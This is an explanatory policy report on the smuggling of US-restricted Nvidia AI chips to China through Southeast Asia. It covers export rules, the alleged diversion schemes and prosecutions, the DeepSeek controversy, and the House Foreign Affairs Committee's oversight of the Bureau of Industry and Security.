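# The House Foreign Affairs Committee and AI chip smuggling through Southeast Asia

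## How restricted chips pass through Southeast Asia, and what the Committee can do about it

The US House Foreign Affairs Committee ("the Committee") has jurisdiction over export control law, which determines what American companies may sell abroad and to whom. For goods with both civilian and military uses, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, grants or refuses licenses, and investigates violations. Since October 2022 the rules have covered the most powerful AI chips, most of which come from the American company Nvidia.

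Prosecutors, reporters and researchers have since described a large unlicensed flow of these chips to China, some of it through Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Committee's members seem to have said little about it in 2023, but by December 2026 they were taking sworn testimony from Nvidia's leaders.

### The chips and the rules

BIS issued the first controls on October 7, 2022, and tightened them a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rules are based on a chip's performance, and in practice they cover Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 and the newer Blackwell generation, such as the B200. They also depend on who owns the buyer. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a subsidiary of a Chinese company has needed a license since November 2023, wherever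 it operates.

The United States has changed its limits on AI chip exports to China several times. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the limits; the Trump administration halted its export in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing license applications for the H200 case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States and safeguards on remote access. But on July 14, 2026, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

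*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives three reasons Chinese developers seek restricted Nvidia chips: they perform better than the chips Chinese labs can legally buy, are more plentiful, and have more mature software. Of 22 notable AI models built entirely in China by 2025, the paper counts two that used Chinese chips for training. A January 2026 congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Gabe Amo (2026) cites projections that China will not make a chip to match the H200 until 2028. Demand for restricted chips may be weaker now than those figures imply. By August 2026, when the first licensed H200s were arriving, James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, judged that domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market.

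### One diversion, step by step

Transshipment, or sending goods through an intermediate country, is an ordinary part of trade. It becomes diversion when the goods go to a buyer, country or use that their export authorization does not allow.

A company in China that wants a few hundred H100s first needs a buyer outside China. The buyer can be a shell company in Singapore with little more than an address and a bank account, or a real cloud business in Malaysia with its own data center. CNAS treats these as separate routes. Shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers. A cloud business can order much larger lots directly from a server builder or chip maker, because data centers need thousands of chips. It can then install some of the chips and send the rest to China.

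The buyer orders servers with the chips already inside. The server maker asks who will use them and where, and the buyer provides documents that falsely name itself, or another plausible firm, as the end user. The scheme depends on this false statement. Until November 2026, a shipment to a non-Chinese customer in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand generally needed no license, so no BIS licensing officer had reason to review the deal beforehand.

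Once the servers arrive, brokers move them to China. Sellers told journalists that they relabeled shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS. The last leg is easier because selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out. In the largest American prosecution so far, the government alleges that the go-between company had no room for most of the servers it ordered.

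Two kinds of inspection could expose this. Nvidia's staff visit some installations, and Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, describes a $120 million order large enough to trigger such a visit. US officials can also make an end-use check, a visit or inquiry to confirm that an exported item is at the location listed in its paperwork. The U.S. Code (*§ 4820. Enforcement*) authorizes these checks, which it calls post-shipment verifications. But inspectors learn only where the servers are on the day of the check. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a report by the think tank CSIS, argues that analysts underrate evasion because they study each method alone, while smugglers combine several. It proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require the use of approved shipping firms, which would shift the checks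 to the companies that handle the chips before they reach the buyer.

### Invoices, smuggled servers and rented time

Public argument about Singapore often runs together three things that have little to do with one another.

A multinational can pay through its Singapore office for servers that go to a data center on another continent. A large Singapore figure in a table of Nvidia's sales by billing location is therefore weak evidence of where the chips are, and no evidence that anyone smuggled them.

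Smuggling is physical: the servers cross into China without a license.

In remote use, a Chinese company rents time on servers in a country such as Malaysia and works over the network, so the chips stay outside China. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that firms such as Singapore's Megaspeed built a business on such rentals. In April 2026, Epoch wrote that US rules still generally permitted them, subject to limits on end use and screening against sanctions lists.

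That position changed on November 19, 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the new test. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of computing power. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s running at full capacity, or about 16,000 units per chip. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also makes assertions about the legal status of earlier rental deals that Morrison Foerster calls contestable, so it is now less certain that those deals were lawful.

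The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts qualifying US-headquartered customers. Unusually, the rule was written outside BIS, whose press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary might buy chips outright and keep them in Malaysia. BIS holds that such a purchase has needed a license since 2023, even though the chips never enter China and nobody rents them. Quartz (2026) reported on whether some Chinese firms bought Blackwell chips this way without licenses after May 2025, when the administration announced it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales.

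### How many chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so every total comes from a model. Epoch's central estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, with a 90% range of 110,000 to 751,000.

Epoch's estimate of chip smuggling into China combines two calculations. The first counts chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, reduced the total because some claims may be false or exaggerated, and then scaled it up to include undetected schemes, assuming about a quarter come to light. The second estimates sales inside China. Epoch multiplied the number of dealers (an estimated 20 to 200 in 2025) by the chips each might sell in a year (from a couple of hundred to 12,000, and more during the months of the H20 ban), then added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. Both calculations use ranges instead of single figures.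 A computer draws a value from each range, calculates a total, and repeats this many times, a method known as Monte Carlo simulation. The spread of those totals gives the estimate's range.

Epoch's estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling schemes that come to light, which is its least supported input and is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two sets of allegations, concerning Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for about 130,000 of the roughly 157,000 chips in the list of cases, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's unaccounted-for chips reached China. CNAS had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's estimate is of the same order, which lends some support to both, but the two are not fully independent because Epoch modeled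 its dealer calculation closely on CNAS's work. It seems safe to say that at least tens of thousands of chips were smuggled a year. Epoch's total does not include rented computing.

### What the Committee can do

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Foreign Affairs, 119th Congress* (2025) give the full Committee responsibility for legislation and oversight on export licensing policy for dual-use technology. Its strongest power is over bills, which members amend and vote on at a session called a markup. A majority of the Committee must be present to send a bill to the House. A markup can involve many bills, and before the one on April 22, 2026, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) endorsed fifteen on export controls and BIS. A bill that clears the Committee still needs approval from the House, the Senate and usually the president, and until then BIS can continue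 its existing policies.

Hearings are quicker to arrange but less thorough. Each member normally gets five minutes with a witness, including the answers, which is little time to trace a chain of shell companies. The Committee can put witnesses under oath, request documents from agencies and companies by letter, and authorize subpoenas by a vote with a majority of members present.

The Committee also has a less well-known power to obtain license data. BIS must keep license applications and investigative evidence from the public, but § 4820 requires it to give them to a congressional committee with jurisdiction if the chair or ranking minority member asks. The minority party can therefore see the files without the majority's consent. Members may not disclose confidential material unless the full committee finds that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. A neighboring section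 requires the president to give the Committee advance notice of proposed changes to the export regulations and to explain them.

In August 2025, Congress required BIS to report to the Committee each year on export applications. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025), the reports begin in August 2026 and must give the applicant, item, recipient, value and outcome for each application. They cover only recipients that are both in an arms-embargoed country, such as China, and on one of two government blacklists.

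None of this data covers the typical diversion, because a smuggler who sends servers to a shell company in Malaysia does not apply for a license and, before November 2026, generally did not need one. The Committee could have read every application in BIS's files without learning of these shipments. The new license requirement for the five countries should start to produce records of them.

Press accounts often confuse the Committee with the House Select Committee on China, which is a separate body. The House created the Select Committee on January 10, 2023 through *H. Res. 11* (2023), which gives it "no authority to take legislative action on any bill or resolution." It investigates, holds hearings and sends recommendations to the standing committees. In most other respects it has a standing committee's powers, including the power to demand answers. If it finds that chips are getting past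 the export controls, it can publish that finding but, unlike the Committee, cannot vote on a bill to fix the controls.

### Members, and the hearings of 2023 and 2024

Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, chaired the Committee in 2023 and 2024. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who led its Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee in those years, succeeded McCaul in January 2025. Gregory Meeks of New York has been the senior Democrat, or ranking member, under both. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the Chip Security Act, a bill on tracking exported chips. He also chairs the South and Central Asia Subcommittee, which held a hearing on the *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025) even though its region does not include Singapore or Malaysia. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, and Young Kim, a California Republican, also sit on the Committee.

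Mast's subcommittee held two hearings on BIS in 2023. No one from the agency attended the first because it had not been invited. According to the trade newsletter Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, Mast accused BIS of letting American technology feed China's weapons programs, and witnesses repeatedly cited the agency's 98% approval rate for licenses. Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official, answered that companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal, and called for at least doubling the budget. Mast raised the idea of licensing requirements for university research. The concern throughout was the exports BIS approved, which by definition exclude diversion.

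Two BIS officials, Thea Kendler and Matt Axelrod, appeared on December 12, 2023. According to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *House Panel Grills BIS Leaders*, the hearing may have disappointed anyone hoping to hear about enforcement priorities and resources. The questions centered on why the government had removed a Chinese police institute, listed in 2020 over abuses against Uighurs, from the Entity List, the BIS blacklist of foreign organizations. Axelrod replied that the listing had kept Beijing from helping to stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl. Members also asked about a pause in firearms exports. Late in the hearing, two Democrats, Andy Kim and Jason Crow, briefly raised the subject of resources, and Axelrod asked for more agents, analysts and software.

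Neither report mentions a question about smuggled AI chips, or about Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. News reports can leave things out, and a member may have asked in passing or written a letter, but judging by this coverage, the Committee hardly raised the subject in its 2023 hearings on BIS. That is partly excusable because the trade still looked small, and CNAS (2023) had warned only seven weeks before the December session that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried.

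The excuse had become less convincing by the summer of 2024, when the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and *The Information* all published investigations of the Chinese market in banned chips. The Committee took up export controls that July, but Export Compliance Daily's *House Panel Advances Bills on Gun Export Controls, Entity List* (2024) led its account of the markup with a resolution to block new limits on firearm exports.

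## The DeepSeek controversy and the smuggling prosecutions

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, China, released AI models that rivaled some of the best American ones. The export controls were supposed to make that difficult, so people in Washington began asking which chips DeepSeek had used and how it had got them. Some suspected that buyers in Singapore were passing chips on to China, because Nvidia's accounts recorded larger sales there than a city-state seemed likely to need.

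The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) published a report called *DeepSeek Unmasked* on April 16, 2025, and asked Nvidia for documents about its dealings with DeepSeek. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, later summarized the report in a letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). According to Moolenaar, DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, censors its answers, steals intellectual property from American AI companies, and runs on Nvidia chips that the US restricts.

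Nvidia replied that many customers use Singapore only for billing, which is a good answer to the argument from the sales figures. But smuggling on a serious scale would need only a small part of the Singapore total, and the billing table doesn't show whether a buyer is a multinational that only pays there or a shell company that takes delivery there under a false pretext.

Singapore's authorities raided more than 20 locations and, by the end of February 2025, had charged three people with fraud. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican senator, and Bill Huizenga wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the three had falsified paperwork to hide that Nvidia chips officially bound for Malaysia were going to China (Office of Senator Cotton, 2026). The lawmakers stated this as fact, though it was an accusation. Because fraud depends on false statements, prosecutors could perhaps win without proving where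 the servers ended up. Cotton and Huizenga list DeepSeek as a separate example and do not connect the three defendants to it.

### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek could lawfully get a good deal of hardware. *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled NVIDIA Chips* reports that the company's backer, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2021, before there were any export controls. After the October 2022 rules, Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and sold it legally in China until the US government tightened the rules in autumn 2023.

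Moolenaar's letter quotes internal Nvidia reporting that DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours to train, equivalent to about 2,000 chips running for a little over eight weeks. DeepSeek built R1, the model that caused the stir in January 2025, on V3. If the figure is right, H800s alone could have done the final training, though the figure leaves out earlier experiments. Nvidia's staff were probably repeating DeepSeek's claim rather than checking it independently, since the sentence Moolenaar quoted also appears in the abstract of DeepSeek's own technical report.

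Moolenaar complained in that letter that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek get near-frontier results out of H800s, which undermined the purpose of the controls. He did not accuse Nvidia of selling the chips unlawfully, and acknowledged that DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist when the two companies worked together. The Select Committee's earlier finding that DeepSeek runs on restricted chips does not necessarily mean the chips were bought illegally, because an H800 bought legally in the summer of 2023 became restricted a few months later.

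The smuggling allegation became much more specific in December 2025, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The US had never allowed those chips into China. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips first went into data centers in countries that could legally buy them, where server companies inspected the installations before workers took the equipment apart and shipped it to China. The Information relied on unnamed sources and did not specify the countries, so the story does not establish that the chips passed through Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. Nvidia responded that "smuggling seems far-fetched" but that it pursues any tip it receives, according to ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*.

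On February 23, 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. The official believed the chips were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia, China, and that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of them before releasing the model. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported that the training "could represent a violation of U.S. export controls", and that the official would not say how DeepSeek had obtained the chips or how the government knew.

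Huizenga opened a subcommittee hearing the next day with a stronger version of the claim. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026), he said Reuters had reported that DeepSeek's model "was trained on illegally smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips". Reuters had not itself reported that. The word "smuggled" appears in its story only in a quotation from Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, and in a reference to The Information's earlier report, and the serving official did not use it.

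Huizenga misreported Reuters, but his conclusion may well be correct. If the Blackwells are in Inner Mongolia, it is hard to see how they got there lawfully, because the US was not licensing their export to China. But the official said only that they were "likely" there, and US rules at the time would generally have allowed DeepSeek to rent the same chips in a data center abroad. Even proof that the chips were in China would not show the route, the seller or the countries involved.

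The letter that Huizenga signed with Cotton on March 20 is closer to the source. It attributes the claim to "a U.S. official" and keeps the word "likely". It lists the chips among examples of diversion but does not call them smuggled.

### The prosecutions of 2025

On August 5, 2025, the Justice Department announced the arrests of Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, two Chinese nationals living near Los Angeles. The department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* alleges that their company, ALX Solutions, exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China without licenses between October 2022 and July 2025. The BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* reports, citing court documents, that the shipments included H100s.

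The allegations about the route rest partly on who paid ALX. At least 21 shipments went to freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but ALX received no money from the companies named as recipients. Its payments came from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Investigators also say they found messages on the defendants' phones about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to evade US law. If it holds up in court, this is fairly strong evidence about a small company's trade. Geng and Yang faced a criminal complaint, and neither had entered a plea at the time of the announcement.

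Two days later Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote to Brian Mast, Moolenaar and Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. Carson asked them to hold a hearing on chip smuggling and on whether Nvidia had done enough to prevent or report it. A *Financial Times* investigation had just found that at least $1 billion of restricted chips had reached China that year, which Carson thought hard to reconcile with Nvidia's position that it had seen no evidence of diversion. He also argued that sales to a company founded right after the 2022 controls should have raised suspicion under the warning signs that BIS publishes for exporters. Huizenga's subcommittee questioned the head of BIS enforcement six months later, but it is unclear whether Carson's letter had anything to do with it.

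In an October 30 letter, Senator Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate smuggling through Malaysia and help the Malaysian government stop it, MeriTalk reported. He suggested helping Malaysia screen new data centers for Chinese ownership and speeding up customs clearance for chips equipped to resist diversion. Cotton treated Malaysia as a partner and a market for American technology, a more conciliatory approach than most discussion of Southeast Asian loopholes.

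Three weeks later, federal agents arrested four people in Florida, Alabama and California. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) names US citizens Hon Ning Ho and Brian Raymond and Chinese nationals Cham Li and Jing Chen. Prosecutors allege that they bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a real estate deal, and sent them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Raymond's electronics company in Alabama allegedly supplied the hardware.

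The indictment describes modest completed exports of 400 A100s, an older chip, between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China to fund the scheme. They face different combinations of conspiracy, export, smuggling and money laundering charges. On December 1, 2026, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) still described the central claim about Janford as an allegation.

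Huizenga later cited this case in support of the Chip Security Act. The Office of Representative Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS* refers to "three Chinese nationals" indicted for smuggling through Thailand and Malaysia, but two of the four defendants were American. This small error makes the trade look more foreign than it was, since the front company was in Florida and the alleged supplier in Alabama.

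When the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on December 8, 2025, Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty, in October, to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, with more than $50 million in funding from China. The court set Hsu's sentencing for February 18, 2026.

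Two other men charged in the operation, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston, The Wire China reported. Prosecutors allege that Gong's workers took chips to American warehouses and replaced the Nvidia labels with ones bearing the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and that the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly told inspectors not to mention China and discussed what story to tell after the authorities detained a shipment.

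Gatekeeper is the weakest of the 2025 cases as evidence about Southeast Asia. The department's account lists the destinations as China, Hong Kong and other unnamed places, and does not mention Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand.

The operation drew a sharp response from Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat on the Committee, but he objected to licensed sales rather than diversion. Hours after the operation was announced, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. In a January 2026 letter from Amo's office, the signatories asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether he agreed with the Justice Department that such chips were "integral to modern military applications" and, if so, how he could justify selling them. They also wrote that the smuggling ring had exported at least $160 million of chips. The Justice Department's total includes attempted exports, so less may have left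 the country.

### Dummy servers and $2.5 billion

On March 19, 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed a much larger case. They charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked for the company in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The indictment does not name Supermicro as a defendant, as the company pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

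The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. According to prosecutors, Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm there then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The prosecutors do not identify the buyer or its country. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the indictment lists the B200, H100 and H200 as chips subject to export controls.

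To pass inspections, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already gone to China. Supermicro's compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025. Prosecutors say that Sun later prepared some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection by loosening serial number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the replicas, while surveillance cameras recorded the work. EconoTimes dates the recording to December 18, 2025, the day before the inspection. If true, this is more worrying than the size of the sums, because relabeled replicas could pass an end-use check that only counts boxes and reads serial numbers.

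The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million of them, about a fifth of the total, went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. Cotton and Huizenga, writing the day after the charges became public, described the defendants as charged with smuggling "billions of dollars of Nvidia chips". That is more than prosecutors have specified, but it may turn out to be about right, given the allegation that thousands of dummy servers stood in for servers already sent to China.

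Cotton and Huizenga asked Lutnick to require technical measures against diversion at once, without waiting for their Chip Security Act. The Committee approved that bill 42 to 0 the following week. In his statement on the vote, Mast complained of hearing about Chinese espionage, theft and diversion "over and over again". The Committee's own members pressed for a remedy in this episode, alongside a senator and with Moolenaar's support.

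Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that the four counts were conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Chang remains a fugitive.

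Prosecutors have brought further cases since the Supermicro indictment became public. In *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, the Department of Justice accuses Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of seeking millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a California hardware company to send to China through Thailand. On October 1, 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers. In the department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government. Uko (2026) reports in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* that the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork.

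The status of some of these cases may have changed since the announcements. EconoTimes reports that five prosecutions have produced guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but it does not identify the case in which the ruling was made.

### From the smuggling routes to DeepSeek

Huizenga told the February hearing that the DeepSeek story was "only one of many", then described the black market in chips. His remarks imply that smugglers supplied DeepSeek, because smugglers carry restricted chips to China and DeepSeek has restricted chips. The prosecutions are much stronger evidence that chips are smuggled to China than that smugglers supplied DeepSeek.

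The evidence on smuggling routes is good. Prosecutors in California, Florida and New York describe the same basic method, in which a buyer names a Southeast Asian destination and the goods continue to China. Sun's guilty plea matters most because it comes from a participant in a scheme built around a Southeast Asian company. Hsu's plea establishes that people smuggle these chips in bulk but adds little about the region. These cases don't show what share of smuggled chips goes through Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, because American prosecutors mostly catch people and companies within their reach. A buyer in Malaysia who dealt only with suppliers in Asia might never appear in a US indictment.

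The prosecutions provide almost no evidence about DeepSeek. The Justice Department's announcements about ALX, Janford, Gatekeeper and Supermicro do not mention the company. The $510 million of servers in the Supermicro case allegedly went to China in spring 2025, months after the release that set off the controversy, so DeepSeek could not have used them for that release. The 400 A100s in the Florida case would have been a minor addition to the 10,000 chips that High-Flyer already owned.

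The Supermicro case could, however, be relevant to the Blackwell model. The B200 is a Blackwell chip, and the alleged diversion came early enough to supply chips for a model that DeepSeek was preparing in February 2026. The dummy servers also somewhat resemble the method The Information described, since both involve deceiving inspectors in a third country. But in The Information's account the inspectors saw real servers that later went to China, whereas the New York prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone by the time of the inspections. Many companies in China want Blackwells, so a matching chip and date are not enough to identify the buyer.

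Court records could still settle some of this. The Wire China reports that papers in the Gatekeeper case identify the Chinese company that sought many of those chips. According to EconoTimes, Sun's plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Liaw is due in court in 2027, and a trial could reveal which customers in China received the Supermicro servers.

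## Demands for more enforcement staff, more checks and chips that report their location

Prosecutors can only charge the smuggling schemes that someone detects, and BIS does much of that detection. The Committee and its South and Central Asia Subcommittee questioned the bureau's leaders about its budget and enforcement in June 2025, February 2026 and July 2026. Members also backed the Chip Security Act, which would make it possible to check a chip's location remotely.

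### The money BIS asked for and the money it got

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the bureau's request for $303 million for fiscal 2026 before Huizenga's subcommittee on June 12, 2025. Axios reported that the money would pay for nearly 200 enforcement agents around the United States and raise the number of export control officers, who carry out end-use checks abroad, from 12 to 30. Another $6 million would go to engineers and technical experts.

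The request had support from both parties. Huizenga called its 133% increase in enforcement funding "bold and necessary", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Statement* (2025). Kamlager-Dove, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, also wanted a bigger budget for BIS. But she objected that the administration also planned to cut the National Science Foundation's chip research budget by 54%, and argued that the United States couldn't win just by slowing China down.

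Congress gave BIS much less than it asked for. In February 2026 Huizenga said that the House had supported the administration's request but the Senate had agreed to only a 23% increase, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The Senate's figure seems to have prevailed. BIS had about $191 million in fiscal 2025. Legis1, a congressional news service, reported that the bureau's $450 million request for 2027 was an increase of $215 million, which puts the 2026 budget at about $235 million, or 23% more than in 2025. (Huizenga described the original request as a 77% increase, but $303 million is only about 59% more than $191 million.)

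### "There is chip smuggling"

David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, testified on February 24, 2026. Asked whether smuggling was happening, he replied, "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on", according to IANS's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push* (2026). His answer was unsurprising, since his office had helped bring the Texas and Florida prosecutions. More usefully, Peters (2026) conceded in his written testimony, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, that violations "plainly outpace our current resources" and that violators exploit the bureau's small staff.

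Kamlager-Dove said BIS had "only 11 export control officers conducting end-use checks overseas", one fewer than Kessler had reported eight months earlier. Peters agreed that more money would pay for more agents, analysts and officers abroad. Members also asked about delays to end-use checks in China. Peters had "not yet seen evidence" of long obstruction there but agreed that a year's wait would be unreasonable.

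Keith Self, a Texas Republican, thought the fines were too low to deter anyone. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters compared this with the law on arms exports, which allows about $1.2 million per violation, and suggested starting at four times the transaction's value. The comparison is a little misleading for AI servers, because the cap on an illegal $50 million shipment is already $100 million. A higher cap might make a large manufacturer more careful about its customers, but it would do little to deter a shell company in Malaysia that can close quickly. Peters also cautioned against discouraging companies from reporting their own violations.

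Peters argued that enforcement more than pays for itself. In fiscal 2025 it brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, compared with $87 million for the enforcement unit. That is a fair argument for the budget but weak evidence of success against chip smuggling, because the two largest penalties he cited were against Cadence, over chip design software, and Applied Materials, over chipmaking equipment.

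### The 2027 request

Kessler returned on July 14, 2026, this time before the full Committee, and told members that enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle" (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He asked for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, which would raise positions from 299 to 669. He also wrote that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", although his request would only slightly more than double its staff.

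| | Fiscal 2025 | 2026 request | 2026 budget | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of BIS | about $191m | $303m | about $235m | $450m |
| Enforcement | $87m | roughly $200m | $122m | $301m |
| Staff overseas | 12 | 30 | 11 or 25 | 65 |

The enforcement figure for the 2026 request is estimated from the increases of 123% and 133% that Peters and Huizenga gave. The overseas figures are hard to compare because Kessler's 25 "enforcement officials stationed overseas" may include unfilled posts or people who don't carry out checks, while Kamlager-Dove, five months earlier, counted only export control officers.

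According to Legis1, Huizenga also pressed Kessler in July about BIS's May 31 guidance, which appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. If that reading is right, extra agents would find some chips that BIS had already decided to let those companies keep.

### What one officer can inspect

In their written testimony, neither Kessler nor Peters said how many officers cover Southeast Asia or how many end-use checks those officers make in a year. Without those figures, nobody can calculate the region's inspection capacity, but some assumptions allow a rough estimate.

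If an officer can visit two sites a week for 48 weeks a year, that makes 96 visits, or 1,056 for 11 officers. Those visits have to cover every controlled product in every country. Servers can be moved the day after an inspection, so a data center might need a visit every three months. At that rate, an officer who did nothing else could monitor 24 data centers.

Large sites would take longer to check. A data center with 10,000 chips, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers. An officer reading one server's serial number a minute would need about 21 hours, or nearly three working days. This check would not detect relabeled dummies like those alleged in the Supermicro case. More officers could make more visits, but catching a good fake requires someone to switch the machines on and test them.

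Members have sponsored several bills to strengthen BIS. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) lists those due for markup on April 22. A bill from Kamlager-Dove and Huizenga would send export control officers to American diplomatic posts. Another, from the Indiana Republican Jefferson Shreve and Kamlager-Dove, would let BIS hire engineers and analysts at competitive pay outside the normal civil service rules. Self's bill would raise the penalty cap to four times the transaction's value, as Peters had suggested.

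A bill from Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican, and Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. It might do more against diversion than its cost suggests, because a warehouse worker who has seen the dummy servers knows more than an inspector who visits twice a year.

New positions also help only if BIS can fill them. At a November 2025 hearing on chipmaking equipment, Johnson said she was "very concerned about the talent drain" at the bureau, Medill on the Hill reported.

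### How a chip can show where it is

Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as co-lead. Senator Cotton sponsored the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026). The House bill identifies covered chips by export classification number, the code BIS uses to sort controlled goods. The original text, as copied on Congress.wiki, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export or transfer abroad. In August 2025, the House Rules Committee (2025) published an amendment that allowed a year and called for technology that was "feasible and appropriate" when the bill became law.

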